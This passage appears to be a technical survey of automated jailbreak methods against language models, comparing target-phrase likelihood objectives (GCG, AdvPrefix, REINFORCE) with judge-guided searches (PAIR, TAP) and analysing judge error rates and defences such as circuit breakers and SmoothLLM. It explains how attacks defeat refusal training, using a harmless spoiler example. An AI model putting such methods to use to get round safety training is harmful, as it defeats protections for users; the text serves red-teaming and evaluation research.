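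*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) gives an example of each error. The false alarm occurred in an attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, where the search raised the probability of the target opening above 60%, but the model continued with a harmless reply that read almost like mockery of the request. In an attack on Llama 3 8B, a randomly sampled reply was harmful by step 7 and the greedy reply by step 17. The loss on the original target phrase then rose again while the replies stayed harmful, so those later steps would have counted as a setback in a search guided only by that loss.

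*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same mismatch on Llama 3 8B. It measured the loss on the opening tokens of the model's own replies to harmless questions, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.24. GCG's loss on its target phrase stayed well above that range even after the attack had succeeded and the model was answering the requests in different words.

### Four attempts to repair the objective

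Researchers have tried to make the score a better predictor of success by changing what the search optimizes. Zhu and colleagues' method, AdvPrefix, keeps target phrases but chooses them more carefully. Yang and colleagues added a request for the opening to the prompt. Geisler and colleagues scored whole replies, and *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) dropped the target phrase. All four groups tested Llama 3 8B and compared their method with a version of GCG that used a fixed opening.

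| Change | Test | GCG with a fixed opening | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-chosen opening (Zhu and colleagues) | 50 AdvBench requests, 1,000 steps | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| Opening requested in the prompt (Yang and colleagues) | 200 HarmBench requests, 500 steps | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Rewards for whole replies (Geisler and colleagues) | 200 HarmBench requests, 500 steps | 35% | 73% |
| No target phrase (Huang and colleagues) | 100 AdvBench requests, 100 steps | 41% | 86% |

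Each change at least doubled the success rate. The last column can't show which change is best, because even the GCG baseline ranges from 12.8% to 41%. The studies used different requests and numbers of steps, and Zhu and colleagues also used a stricter judge, which rejected incomplete and unfaithful replies.

### Choosing openings by what follows them

AdvPrefix accounts for both factors in the sum by rating each opening on its starting loss and its follow-through rate. Zhu and colleagues took candidate openings from models without safety training and estimated the follow-through rate by prefilling each opening and judging 25 continuations.

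To choose between candidate openings, they added the logarithm of each opening's starting probability to 20 times the logarithm of its follow-through rate. Suppose one opening leads to a real answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. The difference in logarithms is 1.39, and multiplying it by 20 gives 27.7, so the first opening would win even if its starting loss were up to 27.7 higher. This heavy weight makes sense because the search can make an unlikely opening more likely but can't directly improve a poor follow-through rate.

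With the new openings, incomplete replies from Llama 3 fell from 22.1% to 4.1% and direct refusals from 45.6% to 23.7%. A longer suffix now helped too, raising the success rate to 69.7% with 40 tokens. When the search could rewrite the entire prompt instead of only adding a suffix, the success rate rose from 14.1% with the old target to 79.5% with the new one.

Gemma 2 improved less, from 11.2% to 42.0%, and 35% of its replies were still unfaithful. The same judge chose the openings and scored the final replies, so the results could be biased toward openings that suit that judge. Zhu and colleagues found that the relative improvements also held with three other judges, so this bias probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

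### Guiding the model to the opening

Yang and colleagues argue that the usual target loss imposes two unnecessary constraints. It forces the model to use a particular opening that nothing in the prompt asks for, and it penalizes small differences in wording or layout later in the phrase. A recipe that begins "Here's how to make small pancakes" would score worse if the target was "Here's how to make pancakes", although it is just as useful.

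They removed the first constraint by telling the model in the prompt how to begin, so a compliant reply would naturally contain the target, and the second by scoring only the first two tokens. They used the search to optimize one text on 20 requests and tested it on 200, repeating each experiment three times.

| Version | Success on Llama 3 8B | Average on seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| Both constraints kept | 31.5% | 18.4% |
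| Only the strict wording removed | 25.8% | 14.1% |
| Only the unrequested opening removed | 51.0% | 44.8% |
| Both removed | 85.2% | 50.3% |

Most of the improvement on other models came from asking for the opening. Scoring fewer tokens didn't help without that change, and helped transfer only a little with it. When the search was run on Llama 2, asking for the opening raised its success rate from 50.8% to 81.7%, and also removing the strict wording gave 77.8%.

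The baseline's results on Llama 3 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 27.6 percentage points, almost as large as the average. The final version's standard deviation was 0.3 points. The new objective may therefore have made the search more reliable as well as more effective. The comparison doesn't include the instruction without any search, so part of the gain could come from the instruction alone, as with the templates that Andriushchenko and colleagues used.

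### Rewarding whole replies

Geisler and colleagues moved closer to measuring success itself. Their objective is the average reward over all the replies *y* that the model might give:

E[reward] = Σ P(*y* | *x*) × reward(*y*)

A judge model gives each reply a reward between 0 and 1. If the reward equals the probability that the reply is harmful, the average reward is the overall probability of a harmful reply. The formula doesn't depend on any particular opening, so in principle it avoids both false alarms and missed successes, except those caused by the judge's mistakes.

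The sum has too many terms to calculate, so the program estimates it from up to four replies: a fixed target reply, a random sample, the greedy reply, and the likeliest harmful reply found so far. It gives each reply a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward of the others. If only the first of three replies about the detective novel names the murderer, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and their weights are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The program then looks for changes to the prompt that make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. This method, called REINFORCE, still uses log-probabilities, but the replies it scores change during the search.

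Adding a random reply to the fixed target barely raised the success rate on Llama 3. Adding the most likely harmful reply helped raise it to 56%, and adding the greedy reply raised it to 73%. The new objective especially helped in choosing between candidate prompts. Even with random replacements instead of gradients, choosing candidates by reward worked much better than ordinary GCG.

In these GCG experiments, the same judge provided the rewards and determined which attacks had succeeded. Geisler and colleagues also tested the objective with a different search method, projected gradient descent, and used separate judges for the two roles. The objective still raised the success rate, from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2. These gains were smaller than those with GCG, though the change of search method may account for some of the difference.

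The choice of objective can also change how strong a defence appears. Circuit breakers are a form of training meant to disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Against Llama 3 with this defence, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with a fixed opening and 23% with the new objective. On requests where the attack had already worked against the undefended model, using that model's harmful replies as targets raised the rate to 50%. Many of the defended model's replies broke down into a kind of stutter towards the end, so these rates may overstate how useful the answers were.

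### Dropping the target phrase

Huang and colleagues start with the model's own reply, usually a refusal, and alter a numerical version of it until a judge model classes it as unsafe. A penalty keeps the altered reply close in meaning to the original so that the text stays plausible. The program then changes the prompt to push the model's output toward the altered reply, and repeats both stages, so the target changes as the model's replies change.

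The advantage was less consistent on HarmBench than on AdvBench. On Llama 3, the method succeeded on 72% of HarmBench requests, compared with 75% for PAIR, an older method in which a second model rewrites the prompt. On Mistral 7B, it succeeded on 57%, compared with 63% for GCG. The limit of 100 steps put some methods at a disadvantage. AdvPrefix scored 17% on Llama 3 in this AdvBench comparison, below the 54.6% that Zhu and colleagues reported after 1,000 steps.

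Searching for replies that a judge will accept can also produce replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes. To check for this, Huang and colleagues measured success with a different judge from the one used in the search. They also had three more models assess the replies from Llama 3, and the success rate ranged from 61% to 92%. The method still ranked first or tied for first with two of the three, so it did more than exploit one judge's weaknesses, but its actual success rate is uncertain.

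### Searching the replies to one prompt

All these methods change the prompt. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) keep the prompt fixed and search the model's possible replies. They define the jailbreak oracle problem as determining whether a given model, prompt and way of choosing tokens allow a sufficiently likely reply that a judge would count as a jailbreak.

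Their program, BOA, first samples ten ordinary replies. If none succeeds, it explores the possible replies as a tree, where each branch adds a token. A judge scores partial replies, and the program continues with the most promising branches. Over the first 20 tokens, it tries unlikely words as readily as likely ones, because refusals usually begin there. After that, it follows the model's own probabilities to keep the text coherent.

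Lin and colleagues used BOA on 128 prompts from earlier attacks and compared the results with greedy decoding.

| Model and attack | Greedy decoding | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, GCG with AdvPrefix openings | 25.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen 3, rewriting by another model | 13.3% | 46.9% |

A test that checks only one greedy reply would miss the successes that make up the difference, but not all of them are due to the attacks. On the original requests without any attack, BOA found a harmful reply for 24.2% of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and 21.1% on Qwen 3 8B. Random sampling with a similar token budget found one for 11.7% and 14.1%, respectively.

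BOA's figures show how often a reply it would accept exists, not how often a user would see one. The program accepts a reply if its probability is at least one ten-thousandth of what is typical for a reply of that length. Lin and colleagues describe this as a jailbreak that might appear once in 10,000 replies, but the threshold is relative, so if a typical 20-token reply has a probability of one in a million, BOA would accept a harmful one with a probability of one in ten billion. Many similar harmful replies could add up to a much larger risk, but finding one doesn't show their total probability.

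A search that finds nothing is often inconclusive too. BOA had ten minutes per prompt, and on Llama 3.1 8B it ran out of time on 69.5% of prompts. The result also depends on how the software picks tokens. On the same model, BOA found harmful replies for 24.2% of prompts with the usual top-p setting, but for more than 90% when the software always considered a fixed number of the most likely tokens. If an interface reports log-probabilities before applying these settings, they would be the same in both cases.

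### Reasoning models

Hidden reasoning adds another step between the score and the answer. The probability of success, like that of "Sure", becomes an average over the reasoning *r*:

P(success | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) × P(*o* | *x*, *r*) × P(real answer | *x*, *r*, *o*)

The sum runs over every combination of reasoning and opening. A tester who scores "Sure" at the start of the model's output would be measuring how likely the reasoning is to begin with that word. Even at the start of the visible reply, "Sure" can follow a decision to answer or to decline politely.

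Suppose the model in the detective example decides to reveal the ending in 10% of its runs. In those runs, it begins 95% of its replies with "Sure", and 90% of the replies that begin this way name the murderer. In the other 90% of runs, it decides to withhold the ending, but it begins 20% of its replies with something like "Sure, let's talk about the book without spoilers", and 1% of those name the murderer. The table shows what happens if a new prompt makes the model more likely to begin with "Sure" when it declines, or more likely to decide to reveal the ending.

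| Prompt | Decides to answer | "Sure" when declining | Overall probability of "Sure" | "Sure" followed by the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% | 27.5% | 8.7% |
| Friendlier refusals | 10% | 80% | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| More decisions to answer | 30% | 20% | 42.5% | 25.8% |

The friendlier prompt has by far the best score but barely improves the tester's chances. The prompt that changes the decision almost triples the original success rate, even though its score is much lower.

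The experiments above give little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Zhu, Yang, Geisler and their colleagues tested models that reply directly. Huang and Lin and their colleagues included Qwen 3 8B, which can reason first or answer directly, but their main results don't compare the two modes. BOA would also have to search a much larger tree if several hundred tokens of reasoning came before the reply. The prompts from Sabbaghi and colleagues often worked on o1-preview, so a likelihood score can help find prompts that succeed against a reasoning model. But the researchers scored those prompts on other models, so their results don't show how well a reasoning model's own log-probabilities would predict its answers.

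## Scoring replies with a judge model

A tester can let the target model write a whole reply and have another model, the judge, rate how far it fulfils the request, instead of scoring how a reply is likely to begin. This works on models that return only text, and a reply that opens with "Sure" but contains nothing else useful should get a low rating. But the method depends on the judge's accuracy, and a refusal contains almost nothing to rate.

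### Rewriting a prompt from its ratings

Most versions use three models. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and the judge rates the reply, often from 1 to 10. The attacker model then reads the prompt, the reply and the rating, and writes a new prompt. A run against the model that will not reveal the endings of detective novels might go as follows.

| Attempt | Prompt | Reply | Rating |
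|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who did it? | Declines | 1 |
| 2 | Which characters had a motive? | Names four suspects | 4 |
| 3 | Which suspects had no alibi? | Names the gardener and the cook | 7 |
| 4 | Whom does the detective arrest in the last chapter? | Names the gardener | 10 |

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), from 2023, was an early example of this loop. It runs several conversations with the attacker model in parallel. In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR's official code against a defence they had built. They used 20 parallel conversations of five rounds each, which allows up to 100 replies per request.

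TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), from later the same year, arranges the rewrites in a tree. In each round, it writes several variants of each prompt, drops the weak ones and branches again from the rest. For example, if it has three prompts and writes four variants of each, it gets 12 candidates and keeps the best three. It can therefore drop a bad idea after one round, while a PAIR conversation may use all its rounds on the same bad idea.

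PAIR and TAP both depend heavily on the attacker model. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave each method 10 queries per request against Qwen2.5-7B. When they replaced the attacker model, Mixtral 8x7B, with Vicuna 13B, PAIR's success rate fell from 57% to 37% and TAP's from 76% to 32%. A low success rate may therefore mean that the attacker model writes poor prompts, even if the target is easy to jailbreak.

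### Guiding the search and measuring the result

A judge model can guide the search by giving ratings that influence the next prompt, decide whether the finished attack counts towards the attack success rate, or both. Mistakes by the guiding judge waste queries, but a separate judge can still measure the outcome correctly. If one judge does both jobs, the search favors replies that this judge accepts, and the success rate measures how often it finds them.

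Tan and colleagues used one model to guide their search and two others, the HarmBench classifier and a scorer trained for StrongREJECT, to measure the results. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), *RedDarwin* and *ATTCK-R* (2026) each used a single judge for both tasks, though each study also compared its judge with human labels.

Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, had GPT-5.1 rate the danger of each reply from 0 to 1 and optimized prompts to raise that rating. The average rating for Qwen 3 8B's replies rose from 0.09 to 0.79. Although GPT-5.1 was independent of the target model, the search optimized for its ratings, so part of the increase may come from replies that GPT-5.1 overrated.

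In some studies, the judge that measures success also affects the search. In *TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the program learns from how closely each reply resembles an answer from a model without safety training. GPT-4o measures success and also determines when the program stops, so it influences which reply ends up in the results, even though it doesn't choose the next rewrite.

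### When every reply gets the lowest rating

Fu and colleagues observed that this kind of search stalls when the target keeps returning the same refusal. If 20 versions of "Who did it?" all get the reply "I'm sorry, I can't reveal the ending", the judge rates every reply 1, and the ratings give the attacker model no guidance for its next rewrite.

Yoon and colleagues describe this problem on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Methods that kept no record of earlier attempts often fell into loops of repeated refusals and struggled to get out. RLbreaker, the method they built on, chooses each kind of rewrite based only on the current prompt. It succeeded on 4.5% of requests.

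When the program had a record of its last few attempts, including the type of rewrite, the length of the reply and whether it was a refusal, its success rate rose to 74.8%. The rate rose to 85.3% when the program also learned which past attempts to give more weight. The record can help the program avoid repeating what has failed, but it can't show which of two identical refusals was closer to an answer.

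The upper end of the scale is also a problem. PAIR normally counts only a rating of 10 as a success, but no case reached 10 in Yin and colleagues' runs on 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench.

 

Yin and colleagues found that the official scoring instructions define the two ends of the scale clearly but leave the ratings in between largely to the judge's discretion. They read sample replies at different ratings and decided that at 9 the target had essentially begun to give harmful content. Lowering the success threshold to 9 raised PAIR's success rate from 0% to 10% on the same replies. The change made their own defence look weaker, so self-interest doesn't explain it.

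### One attack, three success rates

The 85.3% on GPT-OSS-20B came from GPT-4o as the judge. Yoon and colleagues also reported results from two other judges.

| Judge | Success rate | Requests, out of 156 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 133 |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3% | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.8% | 34 |

They explain that GPT-4o tends to accept replies that are indirect, partial or metaphorical, while the other two judges often reject them. In the detective example, GPT-4o might accept "look to the one who tends the roses", while Gemini might accept only the gardener's name. Their method still beat RLbreaker on all three target models they rechecked, whichever judge they used, so the ranking of the two methods is more reliable than either success rate.

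The paper doesn't specify whether the other judges scored the same replies or whether the searches were run again. This matters because GPT-4o's scores determined when the original searches stopped. If the other judges scored the same replies, many searches had ended at a reply that was just good enough for GPT-4o, and Gemini didn't score any replies that a longer search might have found.

Ma and colleagues report a much more reassuring result. Two people independently rated 100 pairs of requests and replies using the judge's five-point instructions, and only a 5 counted as a success. They agreed with the judge on 95% and 96% of the pairs. The judge rated 47% of the pairs as successes, while the two people rated 42% and 45% as successes.

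These findings are compatible because agreement depends on how many replies are borderline. If a lenient and a strict judge agree on every clear reply, but the lenient one accepts all borderline replies and the strict one rejects them all, their agreement rate equals the share of replies that are clear.

| 100 replies | Clear failures | Borderline | Clear successes | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Agreement |
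|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed sample | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 45% | 95% |
| Mostly borderline | 15 | 60 | 25 | 85% | 25% | 40% |

The judges are the same in both rows. Ma and colleagues sampled from both weak and strong attacks, which probably gave them many clear cases. A search that stops as soon as a reply passes a lenient judge will tend to collect borderline cases.

*RedDarwin* compared its judge with people who applied the same instructions, so their agreement shows that the judge followed those instructions much as a person would. Yoon and colleagues compared judges only with each other, which shows how much the judges differ but not which one is right.

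### Judges checked against people

A judge can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or a successful attack as a failure (a miss), and an overall agreement figure doesn't separate the two. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports both for a combination of three automated evaluators. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled replies. Results for two of the six appear below, on the set that contains no outright refusals. Some of the error rates are derived from published totals.

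| Judge | Replies | Agreement | False positives, share of failures | Misses, share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RedDarwin*, against the first person | 100 | 95% | 8.6% | 0% |
| *RedDarwin*, against the second person | 100 | 96% | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 600 | 89.0% | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| JailbreakBench's judge | 330 | 85.5% | 11.7% | 24.7% |
| JADES | 330 | 95.2% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

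The judge in *RedDarwin* disagreed with the first human rater five times, each time with a false positive, so it slightly overstates success. The *AI Security Leaderboard* evaluators understate it, because they rarely count a failed attack as a success but miss almost a quarter of the real jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported false positives from their judge on Claude 2.1, so the success rate for that model is probably too high.

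JailbreakBench's judge labeled 85 of the 330 replies as successes, fairly close to the 73 that people counted, but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It wrongly labeled 30 replies as successes and missed 18 real ones. It agreed with people on 85.5% of the replies, while a judge that rejected every reply would have agreed on 78%.

JADES splits a request into smaller questions, scores the answer to each and combines the scores. It did best on both of Mu's sets. JADES and JailbreakBench's judge ran on the same underlying model, so the difference between their results comes from how each used that model. One of the sets came from JADES's developers, who may have built their own idea of success into the labels, but that can't explain JADES's lead on the other set.

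Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for what two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports 85.2% agreement on whether replies were coherent, but a kappa of only 0.24, because nearly every reply was coherent and chance alone would have produced agreement of about 80%. On whether the target had complied, the paper's main judge agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 replies, with a kappa of 0.90, and all five errors were false positives.

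The choice of judge model also matters. *ATTCK-R* tested three on 279 conversations labelled by two cybersecurity PhD students. It compared their F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted replies that are real successes with the share of real successes that the judge finds. GPT-OSS-20B scored 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen 3 8B 62%.

The paper estimates a false-positive rate of 12% and a miss rate of 15%, and concludes that its success rates are accurate to about 2.5 percentage points. That holds only in the middle of the range. For a true success rate *p*, the expected error is:

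0.12 × (1 − *p*) − 0.15 × *p* = 0.12 − 0.27*p*

At a true rate of 10%, the judge would report about 19%, and at 90% it would report about 78%. The error stays within 2.5 points only for true rates between roughly 35% and 54%. Judge errors can therefore make a strong defence look weaker than it is and a strong attack look less effective.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results for judge models. The team collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, and tested four widely used judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many judges did little better than guessing.

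This is partly because people labelled only replies that another automated judge, StrongREJECT's, had already accepted. The test therefore left out the plain refusals that raise most judges' accuracy. The result is a reason to be careful with judges' scores on doubtful replies, but it doesn't mean that judges are right only half the time in ordinary use. The paper also contradicts itself on how often StrongREJECT's judge was correct. Its counts imply that 22% of the accepted replies were harmful, but the percentage printed beside them is 78%.

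Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but disagreed with the human labels. A majority vote helps when judges make different mistakes, but these judges often made the same ones.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

A judge model that wasn't trained on the novel or given its text can't check whether a reply names the right murderer. If it gives high ratings to confident, detailed answers, the search may select a prompt that makes the target write "The murderer is the cook, who hid the knife in the flour", which the judge rates 10 even though the murderer is the gardener. This is over-optimisation against a judge, in which the search keeps raising the rating after the replies have stopped improving.

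A search can end on a false positive even if the judge only decides when to stop. With a false-positive rate of 2.3%, as in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a single failed reply is unlikely to pass. But if a program tries 50 prompts, all of them fail, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one reply passes is 1 − 0.977⁵⁰, or 69%. Real errors are probably not independent, because the 50 replies answer the same request, but a judge can still be far less reliable over a whole search than on a single reply.

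Schwinn and colleagues studied Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a prompt and samples up to 10,000 replies. To correct for replies the judge wrongly accepted, they multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted replies that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

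The correction is rough because it assumes only one accepted reply per request. If the precision is 0.3, one accepted reply has a 30% chance of being a real success, but five independent ones have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of including at least one. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several accepted replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

REINFORCE, the method from Geisler and colleagues, uses a judge's ratings as rewards. On the replies it drew from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge ranked a harmful reply above a harmless one only 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The figure was 64% for ordinary GCG, which doesn't use a judge to guide the search.

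Human ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat as the attacks progressed. The raters saw only replies that a judge had accepted, so later steps may still have produced more such replies. The comparison between attacks is also flawed, because the paper groups PAIR with the methods that ignore judge feedback even though it describes PAIR as using that feedback.

Over-optimisation is easier to detect when a separate judge measures success. Tan and colleagues stopped their search when its own judge's rating reached a threshold, and measured success with the HarmBench classifier. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased the success rate from 87.8% to 90.6%. Raising it again to 0.9 increased the average number of queries from 13.0 to 22.3 but brought no further gain in the success rate.

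### Adjusting the scoring instructions

To give the search more informative ratings, *Align to Misalign* (Koo, Kim and Kim, 2025) introduces AMIS, which changes the judge's scoring instructions as well as the prompts. It starts with a scale from 1 to 10 in half-point steps. An inner loop rewrites prompts to raise their ratings, and an outer loop then checks how well those ratings matched a yes-or-no verdict on each reply.

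For a rating *s*, the match is:

100 × (1 − |*s* − *s**| / 9)

Here *s** is 10 if the verdict was success and 1 if it was failure, and 9 is the width of the scale. A rating of 8 for a successful reply scores 77.8, and a rating of 5.5 for a failed one scores 50. The program averages these values over all replies, and another model uses the averages to write new scoring instructions.

The yes-or-no verdicts come from a judge model, not people. AMIS therefore adjusts one set of instructions to match the results of another, which passes on any bias in the verdicts. Koo and colleagues report success rates of 88% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 100% on Claude 4 Sonnet, but these figures also depend on a model's verdicts.

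The formula also gives a perfect score to instructions that rate every failure 1 and every success 10, which would remove the intermediate ratings the search needs. If 90% of replies are failures, instructions that rate every reply 1 still average 90. AMIS can make the ratings better at predicting the final verdict, but the formula doesn't reward distinguishing near misses from hopeless attempts.

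### Ratings made of probabilities

Tan and colleagues used a judge called Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing out a verdict. It divides its probability among seven descriptions of a reply, including "refuse", "comply" and "mixed", where the reply does both. It also rates how specific the reply is, from 0 to 1. The main score is:

score = [P(comply) + P(mixed)] × specificity

Suppose the target narrows the murderer down to two suspects. If Jev gives "comply" 0.6, "mixed" 0.2 and specificity 0.5, the score is (0.6 + 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.40. If the target instead replies "Sure, I can tell you who did it" without giving a name, Jev might give "comply" 0.7 but specificity only 0.1, for a score of 0.07. Because willingness is multiplied by specificity, a reply needs both to score well.

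Jev also rates relevance and completeness. If a reply engages with the request and beats the previous best, the program works on whichever is weaker, specificity or completeness. Otherwise it changes its approach, and when it has tried every approach, it restarts from the best conversation so far. With only a single rating of 4, the program couldn't determine whether to ask for more detail or start again.

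With 10 queries per request, this method averaged a success rate of 84.4% on AdvBench across five open models, compared with 72.6% for TAP and 58.8% for PAIR. On Claude Haiku 5.5, it reached 19%, compared with 15% for TAP and 2% for PAIR. The HarmBench classifier scored all of these results, so they don't rely on Jev's ratings of its own search. But the method also manages its attempts differently from PAIR and TAP, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of better ratings.

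Jev's probabilities estimate how to classify a finished reply, while the target's log-probabilities measure how likely it is to write a given word next. The target's log-probabilities also cover words that don't appear in the reply, so they can differ between two prompts that get the same refusal.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability of opening with "Sure" | 0.000001 | 0.02 |
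| Reply | "I'm sorry, I can't reveal the ending" | "I'm sorry, I can't reveal the ending" |
| Judge's probability that the reply complies | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If two prompts get the same refusal, a finer rating scale can't help the judge separate them. Different refusals may get slightly different ratings, but a friendlier refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the target is closer to answering. Once the target starts to answer, the judge has an advantage over log-probabilities because it can evaluate what comes after "Sure".

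## Likelihood scores and judge scores compared

A likelihood score is most useful while the target model is still refusing, and a judge score once the target has started to answer. The two also differ in required access, cost and types of error.

| | Likelihood score | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How the target is likely to begin its reply | How far a finished reply fulfils the request |
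| While every reply is a refusal | Can still rank prompts, if the interface lists the tokens it needs | Nearly the same for every prompt |
| Tokens the target writes per evaluation | Often one | A whole reply, often several hundred |
| Access needed | Log-probabilities, or many samples | Text only, plus a judge model |
| Typical error | Favours a prompt that gets "Sure" but no answer | Accepts a vague or wrong answer that another judge would reject |

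A first-token score uses far fewer output tokens than a full reply, but the relative difference in cost is smaller because the target has to read the prompt in both cases. Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens, a full reply has 200, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. A first-token score then costs the equivalent of 505 input tokens and a full reply 1,500, or about three times as much. With a 50-token prompt, the full reply costs about 19 times as much. These figures exclude the cost of the tokens the judge reads.

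Judge-guided searches usually need far fewer evaluations. *Tree of Attacks* (2023), which introduced TAP, compares it with published results for GCG. The two had the same success rate on Vicuna 13B, and GCG did better on Llama 2 7B, but GCG used orders of magnitude more queries. Part of the difference in queries arises because TAP rewrites the whole prompt at each step, while GCG changes one token.

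### How the two scores are related

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, proved that improving a judge's average rating is, for small changes, the same as raising the likelihood of a particular mix of replies. Let *h*(*y*) be the judge's rating of reply *y*. The average rating for prompt *x* is:

*E* = Σ P(*y* | *x*) × *h*(*y*)

A small change in P(*y* | *x*) equals P(*y* | *x*) times the change in its logarithm. Applying this to each term and dividing by *E* gives their result, in which ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the prompt:

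∇ log *E* = Σ *w*(*y*) × ∇ log P(*y* | *x*), where *w*(*y*) = P(*y* | *x*) × *h*(*y*) / *E*

The weights *w* add up to 1. A reply gets a large weight if the model is fairly likely to give it and the judge rates it highly. Suppose the model that will not reveal the endings of detective novels has three possible replies to "Who did it?"

| Reply | Probability | Rating | Probability × rating | Weight |
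|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0.980 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hints at someone who works outdoors | 0.015 | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.375 |
| Names the gardener | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.625 |

To raise the average rating, a search should make the last two replies more likely, giving more weight to the one that names the gardener. A search with a fixed target phrase puts all the weight on one opening, which may not lead to either reply.

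However, the tester has to find useful replies before weighting them. Ten samples from this model would all be refusals 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Every rating would then be zero and could not guide the search, whereas a fixed target phrase guides it from the first step.

Geisler and colleagues dealt with this by including the target phrase among the replies they scored. They also found that their judge's ratings were nearly always close to 0 or 1, which gave the search little guidance even after some replies had improved. They therefore had the judge also rate the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply, so that a promising beginning could raise the score.

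### Distance from refusal against TAP

Fu and colleagues compared their complete attack with TAP on the 520 AdvBench requests, using the HarmBench classifier to judge the final replies. Their method chooses a template, then makes random changes to a 30-token suffix and keeps the version that moves the first token farthest from the refusal distribution.

| Target | TAP | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
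| Llama 3 8B | 55.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.5% | 97.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5% | 63.8% |

Claude returns no log-probabilities, so each of its first-token distributions was estimated from ten samples. The estimated probabilities are therefore multiples of 0.1, which may still be precise enough to detect a large shift away from the usual refusal.

These gaps are large, but TAP's attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B, may have put it at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues had found that changing the attacker model could cut TAP's success rate by more than half. ReNeLLM, another method in the comparison, uses no log-probabilities and has a language model rewrite requests as fictional or nested tasks. It reached 93.0% on GPT-4.1, much closer to the 97.3%, but only 61.9% on Llama 3.

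The researchers then removed parts of their method and tested it on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench. The first row shows TAP's results on the same requests.

| Version | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3.5-mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 52% | 68% | 64% | 34% |
| Suffix search alone | 8% | 15% | 8% | 0% |
| Template alone | 60% | 91% | 81% | 74% |
| Template and suffix search | 92% | 100% | 95% | 91% |

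The templates alone beat TAP on all four models, while the suffix search alone did worse than TAP on all four. Most of the advantage over TAP therefore came from the templates.

Fu and colleagues used both the likelihood score and a judge to choose those templates. They first ranked the candidates by distance from the refusal distribution, then tried the best ones on real requests and ranked them again by how often the judge scored them as successful. The ablation doesn't separate these two steps, so the templates' success can't be credited to either score.

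Adding the suffix search raised the success rate by 9 to 32 points. This is better evidence for the likelihood score, but the experiment has no version that keeps the template and picks suffixes at random, so some of the gain could come from adding any unusual text to the prompt. The experiment also has no version in which a judge picks the suffixes, which would compare the two kinds of score directly.

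The choice of likelihood score mattered at least as much as the choice between likelihood and a judge. In another test on the same requests, random search on the log-probability of "Sure" reached 88% on Llama 3 8B but 12% on GPT-4.1, where TAP reached 64%. Fu and colleagues explain that "Sure" was often missing from the 20 tokens that GPT-4.1's interface listed. They matched the number of iterations but don't report giving both searches the same templates, so different templates may explain some of the gap between this result and their own search's 95%.

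They also tested both attacks against two defences. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, filtered the target's replies. SmoothLLM randomly changes several copies of the prompt and combines the results. These changes can break a suffix that depends on exact characters.

| Defence | TAP, Llama 3 8B | Fu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | TAP, GPT-4.1 nano | Fu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 nano |
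|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 95% | 50% | 82% |
| Llama Guard | 45% | 36% | 49% | 51% |
| SmoothLLM | 20% | 87% | 47% | 80% |

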